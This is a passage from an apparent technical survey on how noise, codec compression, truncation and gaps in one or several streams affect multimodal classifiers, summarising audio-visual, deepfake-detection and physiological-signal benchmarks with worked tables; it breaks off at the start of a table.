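Noise in the training data can change which stream a classifier relies on. Barnum and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to recognize digits, each with a different pair of SNRs for sound and image, and tested each at 100 pairs. They give SNRs as plain ratios. If these are power ratios, 0.5 is −3 dB and 0.0625 is −12 dB.

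Classifiers trained with fairly clear images (SNRs of 1 or 0.5) and noisy sound (0.5 or 0.25) relied mainly on the image. Their accuracy hardly changed between the original sound recording and sound with an SNR of 0.0625. Classifiers trained with noisy images (0.25 or 0.125) and clearer sound (2 or 1) relied more on the sound, and their accuracy varied less with image noise. Classifiers trained with high SNRs in both streams did well as long as neither stream was noisier than in training. Those trained with very noisy images and sound had poor accuracy at most other noise levels.

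A flat curve when noise is added to the sound can mean that the classifier copes with the noise or that it barely uses the sound. Testing with noise in the image distinguishes between the two.

Barnum and colleagues also compared fusion depths in classifiers trained with an SNR of 0.5 for sound and 0.25 for images. Fusion in the first layer matched or beat fusion just before the final layers at every noise level they tested. It also beat fusion in the second layer, except when the sound was much noisier than in training. Early fusion lets noise spread between the streams sooner, but it also gives the network more layers to learn to combine two noisy inputs. Since these networks trained on noise in both streams, the second effect may have been stronger. The task was easy, with ten classes and centred digits, so the result may not carry over to ordinary video.

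Yang and Yang (2026), in *Beyond the Mouth*, varied the noise in the audio and kept the video clean. Their classifier identifies which of 12 sentences an actor is speaking. They added pink noise to the waveform, computed summary features of the sound, and combined these with facial measurements from the video. The test used 14 actors who did not appear in training. The last two columns are for the classifier that uses sound and mouth measurements. Log loss rises when the correct sentence gets a low probability, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

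| SNR | Sound only | Sound and mouth | Sound and whole face | Log loss | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.25% | 83.77% | 82.64% | 0.585 | 2.50 |
| 10 dB | 79.93% | 81.15% | 80.63% | 0.641 | 3.45 |
| 5 dB | 74.52% | 77.14% | 76.96% | 0.747 | 3.27 |
| 0 dB | 63.44% | 71.38% | 72.43% | 0.920 | 3.02 |

The sound-only classifier lost 19.8 points between clean sound and 0 dB, while the one with mouth measurements lost 12.4. Mouth measurements added only 0.5 points on clean sound but 7.9 at 0 dB, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 13.0. Adding the upper face gained about one more point at 0 dB, which could be chance. The classifier with mouth measurements lost points faster as the noise increased. It lost 2.6 points between clean sound and 10 dB, 4.0 between 10 and 5 dB, and 5.8 between 5 and 0 dB, so a test that stopped at 10 dB would have missed most of the loss.

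In *VSRo-200* (2026), a study of Romanian speech recognition, adding lip video to the sound helped most at low signal-to-noise ratios, and the advantage narrowed at 10 to 15 dB. *AVE Speech* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined sound and lip video with electrical signals from muscles in the face and neck, which acoustic noise doesn't affect. This combination was also especially helpful in heavy noise.

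Yang and Yang trained a separate classifier for each noise level, so their curve shows how well a classifier can perform once it has adapted to the noise. A classifier trained only on clean sound would probably degrade more. The separate training may also explain why calibration error stayed between 2.5 and 3.5 points while log loss rose by more than half. Each classifier could learn how much weight to give sound at its noise level, so confidence fell roughly as much as accuracy did.

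## Heavy compression of one stream

Unlike most noise, compression is deliberate. A codec, the software that compresses and decompresses a stream, discards the detail that people notice least, but a classifier may rely on that detail.

### What a codec throws away

JPEG, the common format for photos, first separates brightness from colour. It usually stores colour at a lower resolution, because the eye sees fine colour detail poorly. It then cuts the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to turn each block's 64 brightness values into 64 coefficients. The first coefficient gives the block's average brightness, and the others give the strength of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture.

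Almost all the remaining loss comes from the next step, quantisation. The codec divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to a whole number, which the decoder later multiplies by the same step size. Fine patterns get larger steps because people notice errors in them less. Before decoding, lossless coding packs the whole numbers, and long runs of zeros take up very little space.

The table shows five coefficients from one block. The coarse steps are five times as large as the fine ones, the same increase that common JPEG software applies when the quality setting drops from 50 to 10.

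| Coefficient | Fine step | Stored | Restored | Coarse step | Stored | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 8 | 51 | 408 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| −62 | 8 | −8 | −64 | 40 | −2 | −80 |
| 27 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 13 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| −6 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

With the coarse steps, the average brightness is only 2% off, but the third coefficient nearly doubles and the last two vanish.

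Video codecs such as H.264 also predict frames from one another. They describe most blocks as a shifted copy of a block in an already coded frame, and store only the shift and the remaining difference, which they transform and quantise much as JPEG does a block. If the difference rounds to zero, the decoder shows the shifted copy unchanged. This can erase a small lip movement, and later frames that copy from the faulty one repeat the error until the codec corrects it or sends a frame that doesn't depend on any other.

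The usual severity setting for H.264 is the constant rate factor (CRF), where a higher number means coarser quantization. *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) points out that CRF controls distortion, not bitrate, so a busy video takes more bits than a still one at the same CRF. CRF scales also differ between codecs. To match the image quality of H.264 at CRFs of 18 to 28, the study needed CRFs of roughly 30 to 41 with the newer codec AV1.

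Audio codecs such as MP3 split short stretches of sound into frequency components. A loud tone masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so the codec uses a model of hearing to decide which components it can round coarsely. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) notes that the hearing model in LAME, a popular MP3 program, was tuned on listening tests. AAC, MP3's successor, has finer frequency resolution, and Opus, a codec common in internet calls, also predicts the waveform from its recent past. At low bitrates, audio codecs often drop the highest frequencies.

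### How the damage differs from noise

Suppose a classifier must distinguish two classes by the fourth coefficient in the table, which is 13 in one class and −13 in the other. The coarse steps round both values to 0, an error of 13 that removes the cue. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 13 has the same mean squared error, but the sign of the noisy coefficient still gives the right class 84% of the time. If the cue repeats in four blocks with independent noise, averaging them raises this to 98%. Averaging doesn't help after compression, because all four coefficients are 0. If the class depends on average brightness instead, the same compression has little effect.

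Deepfake detectors, which classify recordings as real or fake, often rely on faint traces of this kind. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that most sound-only detectors withstood noise well but suffered considerably more from compression, even when the audio still sounded good to listeners. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, Aliyev and Rustamov (2026) tested three picture-only detectors on H.264 video. Increasing compression from CRF 23 to CRF 40 reduced their AUROC by 12.8, 13.2 and 21.9 points. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Aliyev and Rustamov explain that heavy compression destroys the high-frequency residue that many detectors use.

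Compression also adds patterns regular enough for software to recognise. Mithila and Farias (2026), in *Multimodal Confidence Modeling in Audio-Visual Quality Assessment*, use a detector for ten video artefacts, including blocking (visible block edges), ringing (ghost lines beside sharp edges) and banding (smooth gradients that turn into steps). In *Tracing the Origins* (2026), a model identified with over 99% accuracy which of four bitrates had earlier been used to encode an AAC or Vorbis clip. It was less accurate on MP3 and Opus, where it confused 96 with 128 kilobits per second.

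Such regular errors can add up in the features, as fixed offsets do. If the frame is not resized, each 16-pixel patch in a model such as CAV-MAE contains exactly four JPEG blocks, so the block edges fall in the same places in every token.

### Streams that are already compressed

Most training data, such as the YouTube clips in VGGSound, has already been compressed by a codec. "Clean" accuracy on such data is therefore accuracy on mildly compressed data, and a compression test adds a second round of compression.

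On the clips Aliyev and Rustamov tested, training a detector on the right kind of compression artefact mattered more than training it on the exact severity. They trained one detector on H.264 video and another on JPEG versions of the same frames, matched on peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures only the size of the error. At CRF 40, the detector trained on H.264 had an AUROC 7.48 points higher than the one trained on JPEG. Including CRF-40 video in the training data added only 1.88 points.

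Repeated encoding can do more damage than either pass alone. For example, a step of 40 turns the coefficient of −62 into −80. A second pass with the same step and block grid leaves it at −80, but a second pass with a step of 30 turns it into −90, whereas that step alone would have given −60. The final error is 28, while the error from a single pass is at most half the step, or 20 for a step of 40. A platform that crops or resizes the picture also moves the block grid, so a second pass adds error even with the same step. Aliyev and Rustamov compressed each clip only once, and clips that pass through several platforms may be damaged more.

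### Speech recognition over video calls

In *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2026) sent test clips through real video-conferencing platforms. They joined the clips into one long video, fed it into a call as if it came from a camera, recorded the screen at the other end, cut the recording back into clips and encoded them in the original format. The table shows the share of words that two speech recognisers got wrong on LRS3, a set of clips from English talks.

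| Model and input | Original | Zoom | Lark | Tencent Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mWhisper-Flamingo, sound only | 0.68% | 10.38% | 19.55% | 11.89% |
| mWhisper-Flamingo, both | 0.73% | 9.22% | 18.53% | 10.97% |
| Auto-AVSR, video only | 19.08% | 90.26% | 92.08% | 56.14% |
| Auto-AVSR, both | 0.93% | 33.09% | 31.72% | 23.79% |

Video alone lost 37 to 73 points, and sound alone 10 to 19. The video and sound figures come from different models, which may explain part of the gap. The error rate for sound rose by a larger factor, at least 15-fold on every platform, compared with at most fivefold for video. But a transcript with one word in ten wrong is still usable, unlike one with nine in ten wrong. In mWhisper-Flamingo, adding the video still lowered the error rate by about one point on each platform.

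The results for a third model, LiPS-AVSR, are hard to use. Two tables in the paper list its audio-visual error rates under different platforms, and the same three numbers also appear as mWhisper-Flamingo's results on English.

Huang and colleagues attribute the audio's part in the collapse mainly to speech enhancement, the processing that platforms use to suppress noise and make voices clearer. They measured formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. In their own recordings, the most common value of the first formant rose from 607 Hz before the call to between 674 and 775 Hz after it, while pitch barely changed. They then processed the original recordings separately with Opus and with three enhancement programs. Opus barely changed the formants, but the enhancement programs raised them.

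This separates the codec's effect on formants from the enhancement's, but Huang and colleagues report no error rates for the two sets of processed recordings. A codec can preserve formants and still remove the high-frequency hiss that helps distinguish an "s" from an "f". Enhancement may well be the main cause of the wrong words, but it is not yet known how many each step causes.

They also point to a version of Auto-AVSR trained on Lombard-Grid, a dataset in which half the speech comes from people talking against background noise. Such speech also has raised formants. On Lombard-Grid clips, this version's error rate rose only from 4.93% to between 7.12% and 12.36%. That fits the explanation, but the dataset's sentences also follow a fixed six-word pattern with few options for most words, which makes a damaged word easier to guess.

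Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to the video, which speech enhancement can't explain, to compression and transmission delay. They note that these distort the lip images the models take as input. The distributions of lip width and height hardly changed, so they suggest using measurements of lip shape instead of images. This is reasonable, but a distribution doesn't capture timing. If the video froze or lagged behind the sound, the mix of lip widths could stay the same while each width appeared at the wrong moment.

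The test also can't isolate the effect of the platforms' codecs, because every clip sent through a call went through a screen recording and another round of encoding after the call, and the original clips did not.

### A lower bitrate for lip video alone

del Blanco, Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masking for Robust Silent Speech Synthesis Using sEMG and Lipreading*, degraded one stream and left the other intact. Their system produces speech for people who mouth words without a voice, from lip video and electrical signals from the facial muscles. With intact inputs, a speech recogniser that transcribed the output got 40.5% of the words wrong. The error rate was 54.5% for the best system with lip video only and 83.2% for the best with muscle signals only.

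The experiment simulated a weak connection by lowering the nominal bitrate of the lip video in six steps, from 276 to 46. This was done by cutting the frame rate from 30 to 5 frames per second, without a codec. The bitrates match the size of the raw video in kilobytes per second, at 96 by 96 one-byte pixels per frame. A real codec would need far less data, and would usually keep the frames but blur or distort them. The experiment therefore tests robustness to gaps in a stream more than to compression artefacts.

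Performance declined gradually as the frame rate of the lip video was reduced to about 15 frames per second. Below that rate, the version trained without random gaps in its inputs got much worse, while the version trained with them stayed competitive with muscle signals alone. Reducing the lip images from 96 to 55 pixels a side, which removes about two thirds of the pixels, had no significant effect. For this system, the timing of lip movements seems to matter more than fine detail in the image.

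### Compression in audio-visual deepfake detection

One of these two systems writes transcripts and the other synthesises speech, so neither study tests classification in the narrow sense. Deepfake detection is classification, because a detector chooses between two labels, real and fake.

*MVAD* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated video with sound, includes a test with H.264, a video codec that damages only the picture. Its results don't support its claim that H.264 is the most harmful of its four alterations. Three of the detectors use both picture and sound, and each was tested on three kinds of forgery. H.264 lowered accuracy in three of these nine comparisons, by at most 1.9 points. On real video with fake sound, the accuracy of the detector AVFF rose from 75.5% to 81.6% with H.264 but fell to 50.6% with noise.

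Compression probably didn't cause the rise in AVFF's accuracy. Its accuracy rose by similar amounts after cropping and mirroring, which suggests that the altered clips were a different selection from the unaltered ones. Many of the other scores were near or below 50% before compression, so those detectors had little accuracy to lose. The test also used only one H.264 setting, so it can't show at what level of compression accuracy starts to decline.

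*Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Forgery-aware Audio-Visual Adaptation* (2025) tested an audio-visual detector on pictures altered in seven ways, each at several intensities, and separately on altered sound. The detector's weak point was video compression, which the paper argues damages the timing information in the picture that the detector compares with the sound. In *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026), one of two detectors outperformed the other at every level of JPEG compression of the frames, so the choice of level didn't affect their ranking.

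Whether the timing between lips and sound survives compression seems to depend on the data. *SAVe* (2026) checks both for visual flaws and for whether lips and sound match. On one dataset, its lip-sync check was nearly perfect at every compression level, while detectors that looked only for visual flaws did much worse. But training on heavily compressed video reduced the overall AUROC to 0.66, which the paper attributes to damaged alignment cues.

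### One compressed input at several bitrates

The most detailed test is on models that answer questions about images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, left the question intact and compressed the image with 11 codecs, including the neural-network codecs ELIC and MS-ILLM, at four bitrates each. One of their tasks, POPE, is a yes-or-no classification of whether a named object is in the picture. Its score is based on F1, which balances missed objects against false alarms. These are the scores of one model, Qwen-Chat-7B, with the bitrate in bits per pixel in brackets.

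| Codec | Highest bitrate | Second | Third | Lowest bitrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 82.3 (0.27) | 81.1 (0.25) | 77.1 (0.20) | 75.7 (0.19) |
| ELIC | 84.8 (0.25) | 84.0 (0.16) | 83.6 (0.10) | 82.1 (0.06) |
| MS-ILLM | 85.5 (0.17) | 84.0 (0.09) | 82.2 (0.05) | 73.1 (0.01) |

The model did better with ELIC at 0.06 bits per pixel than with JPEG at 0.25, so bitrate is a poor guide to how severe the compression is unless the reader knows the codec. The JPEG images were extremely coarse, with quality settings of 1 to 6 on a scale that goes up to 100.

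Zhang and colleagues then separated the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input by retraining another model, Qwen2.5-VL, on compressed images. On POPE, JPEG had lowered its score from 86.2 to 49.9, and retraining raised it to 79.4. At least 29.5 of the 36.3 points lost were therefore due to unfamiliar input, since retraining can't restore information that is no longer in the image. On SEED-Bench, whose multiple-choice questions also cover details such as counts and positions, retraining recovered only 3.75 of the 13.25 points lost to JPEG. The remaining loss is an upper limit on the loss caused by missing information, because better retraining might recover more.

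Some newer codecs fill in missing detail with plausible inventions, which can change the words in an image even where a patch of grass still looks like grass. One of these codecs, StableCodec, lowered Qwen-Chat-7B's score on POPE by an average of 2.7 points across bitrates, compared with 6.4 for JPEG. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in 1,000 images, it lowered the score by 326 points, compared with 236 for JPEG.

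A POPE question specifies which object to look for but contains hardly any evidence about whether it is there, so the intact text can't make up for a heavily compressed image. The test therefore measures how well the model reads compressed images and is a poor measure of fusion.

Text can contribute more in multiple-choice questions about videos. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, found that one model, InternVL2-8B, answered 31% correctly when a black screen replaced the video. When Lee compressed only the video with H.264, accuracy barely changed. Another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 61.1% on the original video and 60.2% at CRF 38. However, some right answers became wrong and some wrong ones became right. Of the 18 answers that switched at CRF 38, 11 were to questions that the model could answer only with the video, a much larger share than in the full set. This is weak evidence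 because there were so few cases, but it suggests that the models looked robust partly because many of the questions didn't depend on the video.

Testing whether one input can compensate for another requires both to carry evidence. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) meets this condition with a system that locates and names objects around a car from camera images and laser scans. Compressing the images did noticeably less harm than compressing the scans. However, the study reduced image quality in one case and the resolution of the scanned points in the other, and there is no common scale for comparing how severe these changes are. The system also has to locate objects, so its task is not only classification.

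*Attentive AV-FusionNet* (2025) used a set of ordinary videos with sound that could serve as a model for testing classifiers. Each of its 65 clips is encoded at every combination of five video bitrates, from 0.5 to 25 megabits per second, and five audio bitrates, from 16 to 256 kilobits per second. The combinations with the best sound show the effect of compressing only the picture, and those with the best picture show the effect of compressing only the sound. The labels are people's ratings of quality, though, so a classification test would need clips with class labels. AVROBUSTBENCH has class labels, but Maharana and colleagues compress both streams at once.

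## Truncation and gaps in one stream

The effect of truncation depends on which part of a stream is missing and what the system puts in its place.

### Where streams lose content

A stream can lose its start or end, have gaps, or be thinned, meaning that single frames or words drop out throughout.

Length limits usually cut off the end of a text. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the similar model SigLIP accepts 64. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) puts 77 tokens at about three or four sentences. The image-and-text classifier in *Multimodal Remote Sensing Scene Classification Using VLMs and Dual-Cross Attention Networks* (2024) cuts or pads every description to 77 tokens, and *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) cuts tweet text to 100 tokens. *Long-CLIP* (2024) raises CLIP's limit to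 248. Some models have no fixed limit because they encode the distance between tokens instead of each token's position in the text, but *Long-CLIP* warns that their performance may fall a lot on long text.

Video classifiers have similar limits. *MM-HSD* (Céspedes-Sarrias, Collado-Capell et al., 2025) detects hate speech in HateMM, a set of 1,083 videos that last 2.4 minutes on average. It takes one frame per second and at most 100 frames per video, so a video of average length loses 44 of its 144 frames. *CLARA* (2026) splits videos into single-utterance clips and keeps the first 100, which cuts the end off 8.73% of HateMM videos. Overall accuracy can hide the effect on these videos, because a 30-point drop in accuracy on them would lower it by only 2.6 points.

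A recorder that switches on late misses the start of a stream. In online meetings, video has a gap when the speaker moves off screen, and it loses scattered frames when network packets are lost or a device is overloaded (Chang, Braga and colleagues, *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, 2023). In medical recordings, electrodes detach and transmission errors drop whole segments (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, *MuteBench*, 2026). Test designers also delete scattered words from text on purpose, as Kang and colleagues do.

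### What the model receives

When part of one stream is missing, the system can fill the gap with zeros, mask it so later layers ignore it, or close it and pass on a shorter sequence. If the model needs a fixed-length input, the system then pads the shorter sequence, usually at the end.

| Treatment | Average over the stream | Position of the remaining content | Alignment with other streams |
|---|---|---|---|
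| Zeros in place | Shifts towards the encoder's output for an empty input | Unchanged | Kept |
| Zeros in place and a mask | Covers only the remaining content | Unchanged | Kept |
| Gap closed, no padding | Covers only the remaining content | Moves forward after the gap | Lost after the gap |
| Gap closed, unmasked padding at the end | Shifts towards the encoder's output for padding | Moves forward after the gap | Lost after the gap |

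Suppose a feature has the value 2 in each of ten segments, and five segments are missing. A mask that excludes the missing segments keeps the average at 2. Without a mask, the average falls to 1 if the encoder outputs 0 for an empty segment. Most encoders output some other value because their layers add constants, so the average shifts towards the encoder's output for a blank frame or silence.

Padding can have the same effect on undamaged inputs. Céspedes-Sarrias and colleagues pad short videos to 100 frames with blank ones, so a 20-second video has 80 blank frames. The training data then contains many blank frames at the ends of videos but few in the middle, so the model may handle a missing ending better than a gap.

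The meaning of a zero also depends on how the system scales the data. Zheng and colleagues rescale most of their signals to an average of zero, so a gap filled with zeros in a temperature reading looks like a period of average temperature. Their software also gives each model a mask, but a model that only multiplies its input by the mask still gets zeros with no sign that they are artificial. A model that applies the mask in its attention layers can give the missing positions no weight.

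Closing a gap causes a different problem in models that match streams by time. Chang and colleagues combine sound and lip video frame by frame. If they closed a one-second gap in the video, every later sound would be paired with lip video from one second later. They fill the gap with zeros instead to keep the rest aligned. An unfilled cut at the start of a stream also shifts everything after it, but one at the end doesn't affect the alignment.

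### A decisive word in the last fifth

A ten-second spoken film review might sound favourable until the speaker ends with "but I can't recommend it", where "can't" lasts from 9.0 to 9.5 seconds. The table shows what happens to "can't" when the soundtrack loses two seconds (20%) in four different ways. In the last row, each 20-millisecond piece has a 20% chance of dropping out.

| Part removed | Word wholly lost | Word partly lost | Word intact |
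|---|---|---|---|
| Last two seconds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First two seconds | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One two-second gap at a random time | 6.25% | 6.25% | 87.5% |
| Random 20-millisecond pieces | Almost 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time when the word is intact and 50% of the time when any of it is missing. Its accuracy is then 50% after the cut at the end, 90% after the cut at the start and 85% with the random gap. The effect of thinning is harder to predict, because a word with a fifth of its sound missing may still be recognisable.

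The share of a stream that is removed doesn't by itself measure how severe the truncation is. Suppose a speaker says "can't", a word important to the classification, in the last second of a ten-second clip. Cutting the first eight seconds removes 80% of the soundtrack but keeps the word, whereas cutting only the last second removes 10% and loses it. Even the second cut may do little harm if the speaker shakes their head while saying the word, because the video may supply the same evidence.

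Random gaps also test the ends of a stream less thoroughly than the middle. A two-second gap that has to fit inside the clip touches the late word 12.5% of the time, but it would touch a half-second word in the exact middle 31% of the time.

### Text encoders that rely on the start

The decisive part of an image caption often comes first. Lavoie and colleagues found that captions in the long-caption datasets they examined typically open with a sentence that summarises the picture. In one of these datasets, DOCCI, captions average 141.5 tokens, so CLIP's token limit cuts off nearly half of a typical caption but keeps the summary.

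Removing the first sentence from captions lowered Long-CLIP's performance at finding the matching image by 17.1%. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered it by 9.7%, even though no text was removed. Much of the damage from cutting the opening summary may therefore come from the model's reliance on having the summary first, as well as from the lost information.

In another test, Lavoie and colleagues separated position from content more cleanly. They kept only the first two sentences of each caption, which fit within every model's limit, and put copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. Performance fell in all four models, and fell very sharply in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even with one or two copies. These encoders make poor use of later tokens even within the limit, so a text can lose much of its influence well before it reaches that limit.

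Truncating the end of a text sometimes has little effect on results. *NaiLIA* (2026), which retrieves pictures of nail designs from detailed descriptions, found that limits of 64 or 77 tokens did not significantly affect the results of the methods it compared. However, this test and those on captions measure retrieval, and a classifier may need different parts of the text. For example, if a long post ends with a hateful remark, an encoder that cuts the post off before the remark will not process it.

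### Frames lost together or one by one

Chang and colleagues removed half of the video frames in five ways and left the sound unchanged. Their models transcribe speech instead of classifying it, but the results allow a direct comparison of the five patterns of frame removal. The table shows the share of words that three models got wrong when the soundtrack contained babble at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. Two of the models, a conformer (a transformer with added convolution layers) and an LSTM (which processes a sequence step by step), join the sound and video features frame by frame. The third is a conformer that combines the streams through cross-attention.

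| Video frames removed | Conformer, joined features | LSTM, joined features | Conformer, cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.96% | 30.93% | 34.91% |
| Every second frame | 25.90% | 37.19% | 51.29% |
| Random half | 26.61% | 38.28% | 49.48% |
| First half | 29.06% | 41.90% | 49.26% |
| Middle half | 29.51% | 42.25% | 49.84% |
| Last half | 30.03% | 41.94% | 48.96% |
| All | 35.51% | 51.53% | 98.34% |

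In the conformer with joined features, losing the last half of the video raised the error rate by 5.1 points, about half as much as losing all of it. Losing every second frame raised it by only 0.9 points. Chang and colleagues explain that a word with some of its lip frames is much easier to recognise than a word with none. A continuous cut leaves many words with no lip frames, while dropping every second frame leaves a few for almost every word. This fits del Blanco and colleagues' finding that performance declined only gradually as the frame rate fell to about 15 frames per second.

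The pattern of missing frames made much less difference in the cross-attention model, where losing every second frame was slightly worse than losing a continuous half. Chang and colleagues suggest that this kind of attention handles blank frames poorly. The model was also weak to begin with, making more errors with all its video than a version trained on sound alone (31.79%). Still, the comparison shows that which pattern does more harm depends on the model as well as the data.

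The noise level in the soundtrack mattered even more. Removing all the video raised the error rate of the conformer with joined features by 10.6 points with babble at 0 dB, but only from 17.37% to 17.72% with no babble. A test with clean sound would therefore have shown almost no effect from any of the five patterns.

*Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (2023) repeated most of these tests on another model. The model's error rate also rose as more frames went missing, but never above that of the equivalent audio-only model. Gaps also occur naturally in recordings. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024) used recordings of people chatting in front of a television at home, and excluded the 17% of segments that already lacked video frames to control how much was missing.

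### Gaps in sentiment analysis

In sentiment analysis, scattered losses seem to do more harm than continuous ones. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced features with zeros, either at scattered positions or in one continuous stretch, and averaged accuracy over missing shares from 0 to 100%. On a set of Chinese videos, scattered losses gave lower accuracy in 12 of 13 tests, by up to 2.6 points. These included seven of the eight tests whose models had been trained with scattered losses, so unfamiliarity with such losses is an unlikely explanation.

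The results may differ from those in speech recognition because a transcript needs every word, whereas one intact phrase can reveal a speaker's mood, and a continuous gap leaves more phrases intact. The evidence is limited because the paper doesn't specify which of the three streams (words, voice and face) lost features, and most of the differences are small.

In multimodal sentiment analysis, the effect of missing content depends heavily on which stream loses it. *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2022) set the text features to zero in 30% of test examples. On MOSI, a standard set of opinion videos, the F1 scores of five models fell by 9.4 to 12.2 points. Since the other 70% of examples were intact, the loss on the damaged ones was probably around 30 to 40 points. For one of these models, removing the sound or the picture from the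 whole test set made no significant difference. These tests removed entire streams, but they suggest that a cut in the transcript could harm such a model far more than an equally long cut in the soundtrack.

### Gaps and whole-stream loss in MuteBench

Zheng and colleagues compared gaps with the loss of whole streams in nine physiological datasets, including intensive-care records, heart traces, sleep recordings and wearable-sensor readings. They trained six fusion models and tested both kinds of loss at rates of 20% and 50%. For whole-stream loss, they removed each stream with that probability but always kept at least one. For gaps, they removed that share of every time series in separate blocks, each covering 5 to 10% of the recording, at different times in different series.

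Losing the whole stream lowered AUROC more than gaps did on seven of the nine datasets. The exceptions at the 50% level were the heart traces in Chapman-Shaoxing and the wrist readings in WESAD, where gaps lowered AUROC more, but by a margin of less than one point. The difference between the two kinds of loss varied widely, as the six-model averages on three datasets show.

| Dataset | AUROC lost with 50% whole-stream loss, in points | AUROC lost with 50% gaps, in points |
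|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Sleep-EDF (sleep) | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| PTB-XL (heart traces) | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The structure of the data probably explains much of this. In PTB-XL, the 12 streams record the same heart from different positions, so the others can replace much of the information in a lost one. Sleep-EDF combines brain, eye, muscle and breathing signals, which are harder to replace with one another. In MIMIC-IV, gaps affect only the hourly readings, because the X-ray, ECG and clinical notes enter the model as fixed vectors with no time axis. Removing the same 50% as gaps therefore takes away much less of the total input in MIMIC-IV.

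The benchmark is less informative about damage to a single stream because its gaps affect all the time series at once, and what it counts as a stream isn't always a separate input. In CirCor, a set of heart-sound recordings, a missing stream can be a single frequency band of one recording.

The ranking of the models also changed with the kind of loss. On Challenge-2012, another set of intensive-care records, FuseMoE ranked fifth of six when half of the streams were missing, with an AUROC of 0.616, but first with 50% gaps, with an AUROC of 0.793. FuseMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each input to a few of several subnetworks. As a group, the three models that Zheng and colleagues class as mixture-of-experts lost the most AUROC in 16 of 18 comparisons involving whole-stream loss.

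In the main benchmark, the training data had the same kind and rate of loss as the test data. The results therefore measure performance after training with gaps, and a model trained on complete recordings would probably lose more. Maestro's results suggest this, because its training procedure removed whole streams rather than parts of them. With 50% gaps on Sleep-EDF, it lost 7.8 points of AUROC, while the other five models lost between 0.3 and 4.4.

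Zheng and colleagues report two correlations between a model's number of parameters and its robustness. The first, −0.60, is between size and the AUROC a model still reached with data missing, so larger models tended to score lower. The second, −0.03, is between size and the change from the model's score on complete data, which were almost unrelated. Both can be true if the larger models already scored lower on complete data. But each correlation compares only six models, and with so few, a correlation as strong as 0.6 in either direction would arise by chance more than one time in five.

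## Degradation of several streams at once

Most of the tests so far damaged only one stream. Their results would also predict the effect of damaging several at once if the losses from each stream added up.

### When losses add up

Suppose a classifier loses L₁ points of accuracy when only stream 1 is damaged, L₂ when only stream 2 is damaged, and J when both are damaged at the same severities. The interaction is

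I = J − L₁ − L₂

The joint loss is additive if I is zero, more than additive if I is positive and less than additive if I is negative.

Liang and colleagues split information into redundant (R), unique (U₁ and U₂) and synergistic (S) parts, which shows why the sign of I can vary. Losing stream 1 removes U₁ + S, losing stream 2 removes U₂ + S, and losing both removes R + U₁ + U₂ + S. Subtracting the two single-stream losses from the joint loss gives I = R − S. Redundancy raises the joint loss relative to the sum because redundant information disappears only when both streams fail. Synergy has the opposite effect because either failure removes it, so the sum counts it twice. On the sarcasm dataset, where synergy was about twice the redundancy, the joint loss of information would be less than additive.

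The fusion rule matters too. In the earlier example with two sensors, let the noise raise the variance from 1 to 9 in one sensor or in both:

| Fusion rule | Accuracy lost, one noisy | Twice that loss | Accuracy lost, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 18.5 points | 37.0 points | 24.0 points |
| Inverse-variance weights | 6.7 points | 13.5 points | 24.0 points |

When both sensors are equally noisy, the two rules give the same weights and the same result. Under inverse-variance weighting, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses only because the loss from one noisy sensor is so small. A positive interaction can therefore be a sign of good compensation for a single noisy sensor.

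Whether the losses from several degraded inputs add up also depends on the measure. With equal weights, each noisy sensor raises the error variance by 2, so the increases add exactly, but the combined loss in accuracy is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. Accuracy also can't fall much below the level of guessing, so two very large losses can't add in full.

### Paired damage to sound and picture

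For AVROBUSTBENCH, Maharana and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage to both the sound and the picture at once in the test clips of four datasets, each at five severities. Five kinds are digital, such as Gaussian noise in both streams. Six are environmental, such as "rain", which draws drops on the frames and adds a recording of hard rainfall. The other four come from human activity. "Interference", for example, rotates the frames at random and silences up to half of the sound, as if someone were fiddling with the camera and microphone.

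The datasets are AudioSet-2C (16,742 clips), VGGSound-2C (14,046), Kinetics-2C (3,111) and EPICKITCHENS-2C (205 longer clips, averaging 7.4 minutes). The study covers eight models, and the table gives the accuracy of six at severity 5, averaged over the 15 pairs. The last three models in the table were not trained on the datasets' labels and assign each clip to the class whose name best matches its sound and picture.

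| Model | VGGSound-2C, clean | VGGSound-2C, damaged | Kinetics-2C, clean | Kinetics-2C, damaged |
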